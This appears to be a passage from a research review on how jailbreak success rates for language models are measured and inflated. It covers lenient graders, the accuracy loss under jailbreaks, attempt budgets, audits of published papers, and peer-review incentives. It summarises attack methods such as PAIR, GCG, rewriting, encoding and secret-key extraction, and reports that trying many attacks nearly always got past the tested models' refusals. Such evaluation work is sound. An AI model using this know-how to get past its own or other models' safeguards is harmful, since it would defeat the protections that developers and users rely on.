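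In the first experiment, they applied 37 attacks to all 313 of their forbidden prompts and sent the modified prompts to Dolphin, a model that answers such prompts even without an attack. In the second, they applied the same attacks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to produce the worst answers. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it had an answer key, while the first relied on the team's own grader.

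Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, extended the answer-key approach to models that really were refusing. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics or biology, then used eight attacks to get the answers back. In another test they reworded school mathematics problems to mention weapons or crimes, so that a model's existing safeguards would block them, while leaving the numbers and the correct answers unchanged. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

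$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The first accuracy is that of the original model, before refusal training. The second includes only questions the attacked model answered, so a refusal does not count as a loss of quality.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about one in twelve of the problems it answered. Filling the prompt with example answers reduced its accuracy only slightly, as did retraining the model to answer. Across the eight attacks, success at getting past refusals had no clear relation to the tax. On the reworded problems, PAIR and a related attack both got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but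 accuracy fell by up to 26%, depending on the attack.

The two teams disagree about PAIR, which Souly and colleagues found to be one of the two most effective attacks they tested. One explanation is that rewriting does more harm to a mathematics problem, which depends on every detail, than to general advice. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this damage by telling the rewriting model not to change the question, but the related attack still caused large losses. Another possibility is that the earlier grader gave credit to confident, specific answers that were wrong. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right, because nobody has an answer key for most harmful requests.

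Studies also disagree about whether stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss was no smaller for the largest Llama 3.1 model than for the smallest, which has about one-fiftieth as many parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models lost much less. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 attacks on the company's Claude models, using five sets of biology questions with known answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at maximum length, lost 7.7%. They attribute part of the difference to disguised requests that weaker models could not decode, so the choice of attacks may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

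Zhu and colleagues studied only one family of models and used harmless questions in place of harmful ones. They also measured the loss of accuracy separately from whether an attack gets past a model's safeguards, and most of their attacks do not defeat the filters that Anthropic now uses. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a response that isn't a refusal is more likely to be useful when it comes from a newer model. Keyword matching would then inflate results less on today's strongest models than on those from 2023 and 2024, which supplied most of the evidence against it.

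For older and smaller models, the loss of quality inflates success rates in a way that grader validation can miss. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a compliant response as harmful whether or not its content was correct. A grader that agreed with them perfectly would accurately measure how often the model complied but would still overstate how often the attack obtained working instructions.

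### The same attack under other settings

Even a trustworthy grader would not make two ASRs comparable if one attack had more chances to succeed than the other. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack that places the request in a story got one response per prompt from Vicuna and scored 32% with the prompted grader. An attack that rephrases the request could get up to 25 responses, across five separate searches, and scored 64%. When the researchers allowed the story attack five responses and limited the rephrasing attack to one search of up to five, the story attack rose to 66% and the rephrasing attack fell to 16%.

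The rephrasing attack went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50, with the same victim model, prompts and grader. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance in which 50 prompts were chosen, although the researchers ran each version only once and claim no statistical significance. The experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses, because the rephrasing attack also lost four of its five starting points. The second comparison also didn't equalize the number of model calls, since rephrasing needs extra calls for every response.

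They then sent the 50 prompts to Llama 2 once each, unchanged and without the attack, and the ASR was 0% with all three graders. When they sent each unchanged prompt 100 times, using the default amount of randomness in a widely used program for running models, the ASR was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the trained classifier and 50% with the prompted model. Some of the responses were incoherent.

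Checking by hand, the researchers estimated that about 42% of prompts had a real success. They describe this estimate as informal and based on subjective judgement, and it doesn't replace independent labels, but it agrees much better with the prompted grader than with the keyword list. An attack that scored 50% with the prompted grader after 100 attempts on this model would have done no better than asking the same question 100 times.

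Attacks also have internal settings, such as the template that a rewriting model follows. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measured how much the ASR varies when only these settings change. It used 100 HarmBench prompts to test two attack families, one that rewrites the request with a second model and one that encodes it.

| Attack family | Victim model | Settings tested | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Prompts on which at least one setting succeeded |
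|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Encoding | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Encoding | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The best setting of the encoding attack on Mistral-7B succeeded on 81% of the prompts, five times the average. Reporting 81% as the success rate of that setting is accurate, and an attacker who knows which setting is best has no reason to use the others. The figure is inflated when the abstract, or a later paper that cites it, presents it as the attack family's typical success rate.

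Although the headline rate can overstate how reliable an attack is, it understates how exposed the model is to an attacker with time to try every setting. Different settings succeeded on different prompts, so the share of prompts on which at least one setting worked was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single setting's ASR.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* graded responses with the HarmBench classifier and did not check the classifier against human labels on these responses. False positives matter most in the last column, where one in 36 settings is enough to count a prompt as broken. In the data that Gao used, the classifier marked about 16% of the failed responses as successful. That rate can't apply throughout this experiment, because many of the encoding settings scored exactly 0%. But errors may have been more common under the settings that produced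 readable answers, and without labels the 100% for Mistral-7B remains an upper estimate. The experiment also covers only small open models and leaves out other choices, such as the number of parallel searches, that could widen the range further.

### Most attacks score lower, but the models are still vulnerable

Souly and colleagues put existing attacks through a stricter test. They ran their 37 attacks on all 313 prompts against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B, and scored the responses with their own grader. The scores were usually well below those in the papers that introduced the attacks. On GPT-4o, only six attacks averaged more than 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1.

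Not all of the shortfall is inflation in the original papers. The victim models were often newer, and their developers may have trained them to resist attacks that were already public. The researchers also used different prompts, chosen because current models reliably refused them. An average score also differs from an ASR, since a response that is half as specific and convincing as it could be earns half a point, while an ASR would count it as a full success. Separating these causes would require regrading the responses collected for the original papers.

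The same experiment is also strong evidence that jailbreaks can work. When Souly and colleagues took the highest-scoring attack for each prompt, the average score rose to 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 on Llama. An attacker willing to try every attack in the collection would nearly always have found one that worked.

Choosing the best of 37 scores gives the grader's errors more chances to inflate the result. This grader gave an average score of 0.039 to responses that human labellers had rated completely harmless. In the worst case, if it gave full marks to 3.9% of harmless responses and its errors were independent, 37 useless attacks would together appear to succeed on about 77% of prompts. But the strongest single attack on GPT-4o averaged 0.74 on that model and about as much on the other two, which an average error of 0.039 cannot explain. The near-perfect combined score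 may be somewhat too high, but these models were plainly easy to jailbreak for anyone who tried several methods.

A typical attack paper from this period could therefore be badly wrong about its own method but right that the victim model was unsafe. The experiments show that changing the grader or attempt budget can move an ASR by tens of points, and in the translation case by more than 90, but they do not show why authors report inflated rates.

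## Audits of published papers

Literature reviews can show how common lenient grading and uneven comparisons are in published papers, and how often authors admit to them. These reviews usually don't cover rejected papers, so they can show what peer reviewers let through but not what peer reviewers preferred.

### Which graders papers use

Ran and colleagues recorded how papers from May 2023 to April 2024 decided that a jailbreak had succeeded. Their lists name 81 papers, some of them under more than one kind of grader:

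| Grader | Papers |
|---|---|
| Prompted commercial model, such as GPT-4 | 37 |
| Keyword matching | 25 |
| Human labelling | 22 |
| Trained text classifier | 13 |
| Open chat model, sometimes retrained for grading | 8 |

Twenty-five of the papers, about 31%, used keyword matching, and 16 of those also used another kind of grader. One team used keywords to discard refusals and then had GPT-4 judge the remaining responses, which avoids the worst false positives. Ran and colleagues did not record which grader produced each headline rate, so anywhere from nine to 25 of the headline rates could be based on keywords alone.

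Keyword matching was more prominent in the best-known papers. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 attack papers from 2022 onwards that either had many citations (197 on average) or had appeared at leading conferences. Most still used AdvBench prompts with keyword matching. The two reviews probably found different graders to be the most common because they sampled different papers. Ran and colleagues included benchmark papers as well as attack papers, while highly cited papers tend to be older, from before prompted graders were common.

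The sample has no comparison group of obscure papers, so it can't show whether keyword matching helped these papers succeed. Huang and colleagues suspect that later authors used AdvBench with keywords because earlier papers had, and they wanted comparable results. Incentives could help preserve this habit, since a team that adopted a stricter grader on its own would have to rerun the earlier attacks or accept that its method looked weaker than all of them.

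### Whether authors check their graders

Neither review counts how many papers validated their graders, and a search found no other review of jailbreak papers that does. The figures for human labelling are a poor substitute because they can miss papers that validated a grader. Ran and colleagues list only seven papers under both human labelling and an automatic grader, and they list the paper by Souly and colleagues only under prompted models, even though that team checked its grader against human ratings. Chouldechova and colleagues write that jailbreak studies rarely assess a grader separately for each victim model, but they also give no count.

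HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the benchmark by Souly and colleagues all appeared in 2024, each with shared prompts and a recommended grading method. The search found no comparison of grading practice before and after that year, but practice did change in individual cases. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, the attack paper *AutoDAN*, from ICLR 2024, used keywords and a GPT model to grade responses to 50 AdvBench prompts. Its successor, from ICLR 2025 and with the same first author, used HarmBench prompts and two of the new benchmarks' graders.

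Later papers suggest that keyword matching has become less common but that no single grader has replaced it. *JailMeter* (2026) compares five grading methods from attack papers with three from benchmarks, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that widely used graders still define success differently. Even when a paper uses a benchmark's validated grader, that grader has not been validated on the paper's own responses, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed how much worse a grader can perform on unfamiliar material.

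The reported rates at least seem repeatable. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced 30 attacks under the original papers' settings, which for the 2025 papers most often meant using GPT-4o as the automatic grader. Their success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. They reworked reproductions that fell more than 10 points short but not those that came out too high, which may have raised the average. Still, given this result, invented numbers are unlikely to explain most inflation. The reproductions don't test the graders' accuracy, since a rerun with the same lenient grader repeats its errors.

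### When two success rates can be compared

Authors usually present a new attack's ASR next to those of older attacks. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, such a comparison is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and the estimates are accurate. Breaking the first condition is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The difference would not show that the new drug was better, however many patients took part.

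Their main example comes from *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, an ICLR 2024 paper that introduced an attack that changes the victim model's settings. On Llama 2 13B, the paper reports an attack success rate of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG, an older attack that adds a string of characters to the prompt. The same trained classifier graded both attacks.

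The researchers collected 392 responses per prompt for the new attack, eight under each of 49 settings. A separate scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack counted as successful on that prompt if the classifier passed it. For GCG, they collected one response per prompt. The new attack's 89% is therefore close to the share of prompts for which at least one of 392 responses passed, while GCG's 31% is the share for which the only response passed.

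The difference in counting alone can produce a gap. If each response independently had a 1% chance of passing, the same attack would score about 98% with 392 attempts per prompt and 1% with one. Both published figures could be accurate, and the new attack may be better, but the comparison does not show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, which is possible because GCG generates a sequence of 500 strings for each prompt before arriving at the one it uses.

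They also reran the new attack on two Llama 2 models with the original 100 prompts, this time drawing 49 responses per prompt under every setting. With one response per prompt, the ASR stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. When a prompt counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR was much higher under some settings than others.

As with grading errors, extra attempts add little when successes are clustered on a few prompts. If two settings have the same average chance of success per attempt, the one that spreads its successes over more prompts therefore looks far more effective when the attack has many attempts.

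Baselines can have the same problem. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allowed each of 17 attacks about 50 tries per prompt but sent the unmodified prompts only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each and got an ASR of 83%. In the original study, the best attack had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies' graders differed, and the rerun used a setting that makes responses unusually random, so part of the 83% may be false positives. Nguyen and colleagues got incoherent responses of this kind from repeated requests.

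Some of those 160 prompts were not really forbidden. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% succeeded when sent once without an attack. In the category of political activities, Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition". Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against the policy probably in force at the time. For one prompt, an answer would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could help with something, so a model could answer yes without doing anything prohibited. A better grader would not fix this if its task is to detect compliance.

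The second condition fails when graders make different errors. In a 2024 attack paper that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion graded their results in two ways. Their rule-based grader gave an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the figures were 64% and 36%. Unless the graders were measuring different things, at least one ranked the two models in the wrong order.

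Chouldechova and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures and don't estimate how many published comparisons fail. The examples do show that a badly mismatched comparison can pass review at ICLR. The mismatch in the GCG paper favoured the paper's own attack, as one would expect if incentives were the cause. But the paper described its procedure clearly enough for outsiders to reconstruct it, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to mislead.

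### Undisclosed problems in security papers

A wider audit, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), looked for methodological problems in 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 and checked whether their authors discussed them. Language models were essential to the work in every paper, and the papers came from four leading conferences in computer security and four in software engineering. Just over half concerned the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities in software.

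The team defined nine pitfalls and wrote guidelines for recognising each one. Two of its 15 members read each paper independently, then discussed their disagreements and took unresolved cases to a larger group. The team marked a pitfall as present, partly present if it affected only some of the work, or likely present if they had strong reason to suspect it but no explicit evidence. The counts below combine all three labels, except in the last row, which includes only papers where the pitfall was marked as present.

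| Pitfall | Papers affected, out of 72 | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| Possible overlap between training and test data | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions extended to untested models | 34 | 5 |
| Input too long for the model | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt wording too vague, or the same for every model | 23 | 5 |
| Model may rely on irrelevant features of the data | 22 | 2 |
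| Unchecked training data from the internet | 20 | 0 |
| Unvalidated labels from a language model | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text generated by other models | 10 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.71% of the cases. None discussed the most common pitfall, which was failing to identify the exact model. Excluding that pitfall would raise the share discussed to about a fifth.

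Unvalidated labels bear most directly on inflated ASRs, since a model prompted to grade jailbreak responses is producing labels. The 15 papers are the closest thing to a count of missing grader validation, but they can't be turned into a rate for jailbreak research because Evertz and colleagues do not report how many papers used such labels, and some of the labels may have served other purposes, such as training. They also mistakenly give the eight papers in which the pitfall was definitely present as 15.3% of the sample. That percentage would be 11 papers, but the other totals fit eight.

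Authors discussed this pitfall in nine of the 15 cases (60%), more often than any other. This suggests that authors who skip validation don't generally hide it. Weak demand for validation is a better fit, because all nine papers were accepted with the weakness disclosed. Reviewers may have had good reasons to accept them, such as the cost of human labels or the strength of the rest of the paper.

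Three other pitfalls affect how far readers can trust an ASR. If researchers use the same prompt wording on every model, they may make some models look safer or weaker than they are. If they extend a result from a small open model to larger commercial ones, their claim may be too broad even if the measured rate is correct. If they don't identify the exact model, nobody can properly check the result.

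Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of the model version with a test that required no judgement about harm. They gave each model a key, told it to keep the key secret, and then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the response. The ASR was 4.63% on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on another, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A paper that named the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could truthfully report either figure.

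Copies of an open model can differ even more. Developers often compress these models to run on cheaper hardware by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In one set of copies of CodeLlama 7B, the ASR was 18.21% for the uncompressed model and 69.52% for the most compressed one. A paper that doesn't report the compression omits a factor that can affect the ASR more than the attack does.

Papers on the security and safety of language models were no worse than the rest. On average, they definitely contained about 20% of the nine pitfalls, compared with 24% for papers on detecting software vulnerabilities and 28% for papers on repairing them. If the reward for a high ASR made researchers unusually careless, one might expect papers on attacking models to do worse than papers that report no ASR. The comparison is only weak evidence against such an effect, however, because most of the pitfalls have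 little to do with grading and the safety categories cover more than attacks. The audit also left out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where many jailbreak papers appear.

### Attack papers and defence papers

If reviewers like dramatic failures, attack papers might outnumber defence papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted both kinds in the reference lists of 16 systematization papers, which are reviews that organise existing research on a topic. Zhang labelled each cited work by its main contribution, using its title, the review's description of it and, if necessary, its abstract. After removing duplicates and works that were neither attacks nor defences, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

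The ratio varied a great deal between venues:

| Venue | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security venues combined | 2.10 (189 to 90) |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| AI venues combined | 1.12 (332 to 297) |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

These figures weaken the simple claim that machine learning conferences favour attacks. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the cited defence papers slightly outnumbered the attack papers. The combined figure for AI venues is above 1 largely because computer-vision conferences favour attacks so heavily. The balance matters for ASRs because defence researchers want the remaining ASR to be low. If defences are at least as common as attacks at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, much of the work published there comes from researchers with no motive to inflate ASRs.

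The claim could still be true, because the counts exclude rejected papers. Suppose a conference accepted 41 of 100 attack papers and 50 of 200 defence papers. The published ratio of attacks to defences would be 0.82, as at NeurIPS, even though the conference accepted 41% of attack papers and only 25% of defence papers. Similarly, security conferences may publish more attacks only because researchers submit more of them. A preference for attacks over defences would also differ from a preference for high success rates, since a conference could accept few attack papers and still choose the ones with the highest headline rates.

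Subtracting papers in the leading security and AI venues from Zhang's totals leaves 123 attack papers and 131 defence papers, or 0.94 attack papers per defence paper, compared with 1.35 in the leading venues. Defence papers may therefore have more trouble getting into those venues, as Zhang's argument about unequal standards of novelty would predict. But the comparison is rough, because the remaining papers include peer-reviewed journal and conference papers as well as preprints, and nobody knows how many were ever submitted to a leading venue.

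A sample of citations also depends on which reviews it is drawn from. One of the 16 reviews, on attacks against classifiers, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, all 16 reviews together cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. Dropping only the review of classifier attacks lowers this ratio to 1.10, and dropping only the review of defences raises it to 1.92.

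Only one of the 16 reviews in the sample is about jailbreaks, and it cites more defence papers (58) than attack papers (35) because its subject is safeguards. Zhang also counted citations in 21 ordinary surveys, three of them about jailbreaks. One cites 41 attack papers and eight defence papers, another 53 and 30, and the third 25 and 31. All such counts include little of the newest work because reviews take time to write. A direct test of what conferences favour would need the scores and decisions for all submissions, including rejected papers.

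## Evidence from peer review on what reviewers reward

ICLR publishes scores, reviews and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers could test directly whether reviewers favour high success rates. They could collect every submission that proposed a jailbreak, record its headline rate and grader, and check whether submissions with higher rates got better scores. They could also count the reviewers who asked for human labels. A search found no such study of jailbreak papers, or of AI security papers in general. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of whole machine learning conferences and experiments in medicine and psychology.

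### What reviewers praise and criticise

In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They used a language model to sort reviewers' comments into categories. Reviewers tended to criticise low-rated papers for their writing, experiments and methods, while they praised high-rated papers for novelty and sound methods.

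Authors have a reason to keep proposing new attacks if novel papers tend to get high ratings. They also have a reason to validate their graders if papers with flawed experiments tend to get low ratings and reviewers consider an unchecked grader a flaw. The categories are too broad to show whether reviewers do, because a complaint about experiments could be a request for human labels or for more victim models.

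*AppliedScientist* (2026), a paper about a system that automatically revises other papers, examined why ICLR rejects submissions. It used a language model to classify each criticism of 500 rejected papers as a problem of execution, such as weak evidence or missing baselines, or a problem with the idea, such as too little novelty. Execution accounted for 48% of rejections, ideas for 35%, and a mixture of the two for 17%.

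On a separate set of papers, the system resolved 128 of 150 execution weaknesses but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea. The size of the gap is uncertain because an automated reviewer judged the revisions and the sample of idea weaknesses is small. But if human reviewers behave similarly, authors have a reason to put novelty first and validate their graders only when asked, since adding human labels after the reviews arrive is easier than making an old idea new.

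Favourable reviews praise results more often. *FARS* (2026) applied the categories from Kargaran and colleagues to 282 reviews of papers written by an automated research system. Praise for results appeared in 38.9% of reviews that gave low ratings and 64.0% of those that gave high ratings. Praise for novelty rose from 21.5% to 54.0%, and praise for the experiments rose from 52.8% to 78.0%. This is weak evidence that good results cause good ratings, because a reviewer who likes a paper will find more to praise in every category.

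The criticisms in the same reviews may matter more for grader validation. Reviewers found fault with the experiments in 92.9% of all reviews and in every review of the highest-rated papers. Because nearly every paper receives this complaint, it can't do much to separate accepted papers from rejected ones. The committee could easily come to expect requests for human labels without insisting that they be met. That would fit the audit by Evertz and colleagues, in which conferences accepted nine papers whose authors openly discussed their unvalidated labels.

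Reviewers have some power to get extra work out of authors. Kargaran and colleagues report that 23% of ICLR review scores rose in 2025 after the authors replied, and that replies offering evidence were more likely to succeed than vague ones. ICLR accepted 55.7% of the papers whose average score rose and 7.8% of those whose average stayed the same. The comparison exaggerates what a reply can achieve, because authors with little hope often don't write one. Authors replied to 96% of the reviews whose scores later rose, but only 66% of those whose scores didn't change. Still, researchers with a borderline jailbreak paper would have a strong motive to label some responses during the discussion if a reviewer made it a condition for a higher score.

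Acceptance correlates with more than the quality of the evidence. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025) studied over 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that clear writing, early submission and active exchanges with reviewers all correlated with acceptance. These correlations may arise because careful authors do all three and also do good research.

### How much soundness counts

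Some conferences ask reviewers for separate scores on qualities such as originality, which allows a more direct comparison. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, examined 275 reviews of 137 papers submitted to the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing. They correlated each quality with the reviewer's overall recommendation:

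| Quality scored | Correlation with overall recommendation |
|---|---|
| Substance (the amount of work) | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 0.42 |
| Fit with the conference | 0.30 |
| Likely influence on the field | 0.16 |
| Comparison with earlier work | 0.15 |
| Originality | 0.08 |
| Soundness or correctness | 0.01 |

Reviewers who doubted a paper's soundness were about as likely to recommend it as those who didn't. Soundness scores varied about as much as scores for substance and clarity, so a lack of variation can't explain the result. If reviewers of jailbreak papers behaved this way, validating a grader would have almost no effect on whether they recommended a paper, even when they noticed the validation.

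These figures are weak evidence. Authors and reviewers chose whether to share their material, and 88 of the 137 papers were accepted, so the sample probably contains few very weak papers. With 275 reviews, chance alone could move a correlation by about 0.12 in either direction. The low figure for originality is also hard to reconcile with the later ICLR data, where reviewers praised high-rated papers for both novelty and sound methods. The ICLR data is a better guide to what reviewers of jailbreak papers reward, because the sample is far larger and more recent, and ICLR publishes far more jailbreak research than ACL did in 2017.

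Even a weak preference for high success rates could change decisions. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analysed 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions to ICLR 2026, where ratings cluster around the acceptance threshold. It modelled acceptance by ranking papers on their average rating and taking the top 29%. In this model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their overall rating by one level (2 points on a scale from 0 to 10). An impressive ASR could therefore change a decision by raising one reviewer's rating out of four, and a reviewer who took off one level for an unchecked grader would have the same influence.

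Ranking also makes careful authors compete with careless ones. In *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated that NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5% of submissions from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point, although submissions grew quickly. They regard the stable rate as an implicit policy. If reviewers reward high ASRs, a fixed acceptance rate means that a paper with an inflated ASR can take the place of a more careful one.

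### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees to measure how far its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

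| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 49% | About 51% |

The 2021 total includes 118 papers that were counted as agreement because the authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, almost the same as in 2014.

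Committees that disagree this often can't be following any visible number mechanically, because both of them see the same abstract and the same main table. The 2021 results put a rough limit on how closely they could follow one. The two committees' final average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If the disagreements are random with respect to some feature of the paper, such as its headline rate, the correlation between that feature and one committee's average score can't exceed

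$$\sqrt{0.586} \approx 0.77$$

This upper bound is high. It rules out reviewers judging papers by the headline number alone, but that number could still influence them considerably. The bound also describes NeurIPS papers on all subjects, and jailbreak papers could differ.

Agreement wouldn't have shown that the committees were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. The same would be true if they chose the attack papers with the highest ASRs.

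To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. After they removed general harshness or generosity, about half of the remaining variation came from individual opinion. They suggest that criteria such as novelty account for some of this variation in opinion, since reviewers judge novelty more subjectively than rigour.

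The randomness of peer review weakens the demand for validation. Suppose that a paper has four reviewers and each has a one-in-five chance of questioning an unvalidated grader. There is then a 41% chance that none of them will question it. If one does object and the conference rejects the paper, the authors can submit it elsewhere and draw four new reviewers. In the 2021 experiment, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected, with no changes to the papers. Authors who know this may prefer to resubmit rather than pay for labels.

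We can't tell from citations whether the committees chose well. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations among 414 papers accepted in 2014, but they found one among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking the best ones. A high citation count would also be a poor test of a jailbreak paper's validity, since most of the highly cited attack papers in the survey by Huang and colleagues used keyword matching.

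### Whether good results get an easier reading

The experiments at NeurIPS compared reviewers on the same manuscript. To learn whether the result itself affects a review, researchers have to change only the result. Emerson, Warme and colleagues did this in medicine, in a trial summarised in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). They wrote two versions of a fictitious clinical trial report, one in which the treatment made a difference and one in which it didn't. They placed deliberate errors in both and sent one version or the other to reviewers at two orthopaedics journals, 210 of whom returned a review.

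Reviewers recommended publication of the positive version 97.3% of the time and of the no-difference version 80.0% of the time. They also found fewer of the planted errors in the positive version (0.41 versus 0.85 on average). They rated its methods more highly (8.24 versus 7.53), even though the methods sections were identical.

The finding about errors is the most relevant to jailbreak papers. A reviewer impressed by an ASR of 95% may read the description of the grader less critically than one who sees an ASR of 30%. If so, reviewers would be least likely to check inflated results properly. Even the more suspicious reviewers in the trial found less than one error each on average, so a low ASR would not guarantee a thorough check.

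Other studies found weaker effects or none that they could confirm. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed biomedical research manuscripts submitted for publication. After adjusting for study characteristics and quality, it found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval ranges from slightly lower odds to nearly double. Without the adjustment, positive studies were 1.36 times as likely to be published. The corresponding ratio for recommendations in the orthopaedics trial is 1.22, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

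In psychology, Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes an experiment in which reviewers for a 2015 conference showed a real but fairly modest preference for statistically significant results. The researchers cautioned that the division running the conference was unusually progressive about open science, and that its reviewers may have been more alert than most to publication bias. According to Discover, similar earlier experiments generally found larger effects.

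Reviewers may also favour results that fit what they already believe. *Publication Prejudices* reports an experiment in which 75 journal reviewers received manuscripts with identical procedures but positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. Many reviewers of jailbreak papers have watched safeguards fail for years, so they may believe a high ASR and suspect that a low one comes from a poorly tuned attack. Reviewers who work on defences might react the opposite way, but no experiment has tested either guess.

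All of these experiments concern studies where a negative result is as informative as a positive one. A clinical trial that shows a drug doesn't work can spare patients a useless treatment. But a new attack that fails is usually less interesting, because there are many ways to fail to jailbreak a model and only a few of them reveal anything about its safeguards. Reviewers could reasonably prefer the successful attack, but they couldn't justify giving its methods a better score for the same work.

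### Better numbers as a shortcut

Researchers in language processing have complained for years that reviewers use the best previous result as a shortcut for judging papers. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that reviewers face an impossible task because they have to rank papers with incomparable strengths, such as one with an incomplete evaluation but wide applications and another with a complete evaluation but narrow applications. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few hours for each paper, so they fall back on easier questions, such as whether the paper beats the state of the art.

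Rogers and Augenstein also think that reviewers penalise truly new approaches. A paper with clear predecessors and a table of scores is easier to judge than one with neither. This complicates the idea that pressure for novelty inflates success rates. If they are right, the safest submission is a modest variation on a known attack with a higher reported success rate, which is the kind of paper that critics of jailbreak research complain about. But they argue from experience and earlier literature, and don't measure how often reviewers use the shortcut.

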